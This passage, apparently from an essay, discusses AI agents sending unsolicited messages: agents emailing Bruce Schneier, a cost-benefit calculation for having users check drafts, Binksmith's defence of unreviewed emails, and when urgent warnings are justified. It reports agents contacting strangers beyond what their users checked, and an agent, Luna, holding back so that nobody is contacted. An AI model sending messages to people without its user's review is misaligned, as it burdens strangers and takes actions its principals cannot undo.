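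Posting a notice to AI agents takes little effort, and some agents may respect it. The agent that surveyed sign-up forms for discussion sites told Schneier that it had applied to none of them, because the forms were designed to catch agents that pretended the questions were meant for them. It did email Schneier, who had no such form for people to fill in before writing to him. One of his readers suggested announcing online that he doesn't respond to AI agents, so that the next models would learn this from their training text. The suggestion was probably a joke, but it fits Schneier's own suspicion about why agents write to him.

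### Too much contact and too little

Whether an agent should ask before sending a message depends on how long the check takes, how likely the message is to be wrong, and how much harm a wrong message would do. If the user needs 30 seconds to read a draft, and a mistaken letter to an embassy takes two hours to put right, the mistake takes 240 times as long as the check. Checking every letter therefore saves time if more than one in 240 would be a mistake. Judging by OpenAI's harder tests, an agent could easily exceed that rate.

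The same calculation gives a different answer for a thank-you note. If an unwanted note takes a stranger 30 seconds to read and the user 30 seconds to check, checking saves no time overall, and on time alone the operator might as well let the agent send it. This is roughly Binksmith's defence of the December emails, and it leaves out Pike's anger and the effect of many operators reasoning the same way. It also adds together time spent by different people. Because the user does the checking and the stranger does the reading, an operator who counts only the user's time will always allow too much contact.

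Too little contact mostly hurts the user, who can see that the work isn't done. If Luna messages nobody, Sage loses some days but can read its notes, delete the rules and start again. Nobody can take back an email that has reached a stranger. For ordinary messages, this is a good reason to let the agent hold back when in doubt and ask its user, especially about people it has never written to.

Urgent warnings, such as the one nobody sent about the attack on Hugging Face, are the exception, because silence can hurt people who don't know that an agent is aware of the danger. An operator who restricts outside contact therefore needs to give its agents an address that a person reads, and to tell them that reporting problems there is part of their task.
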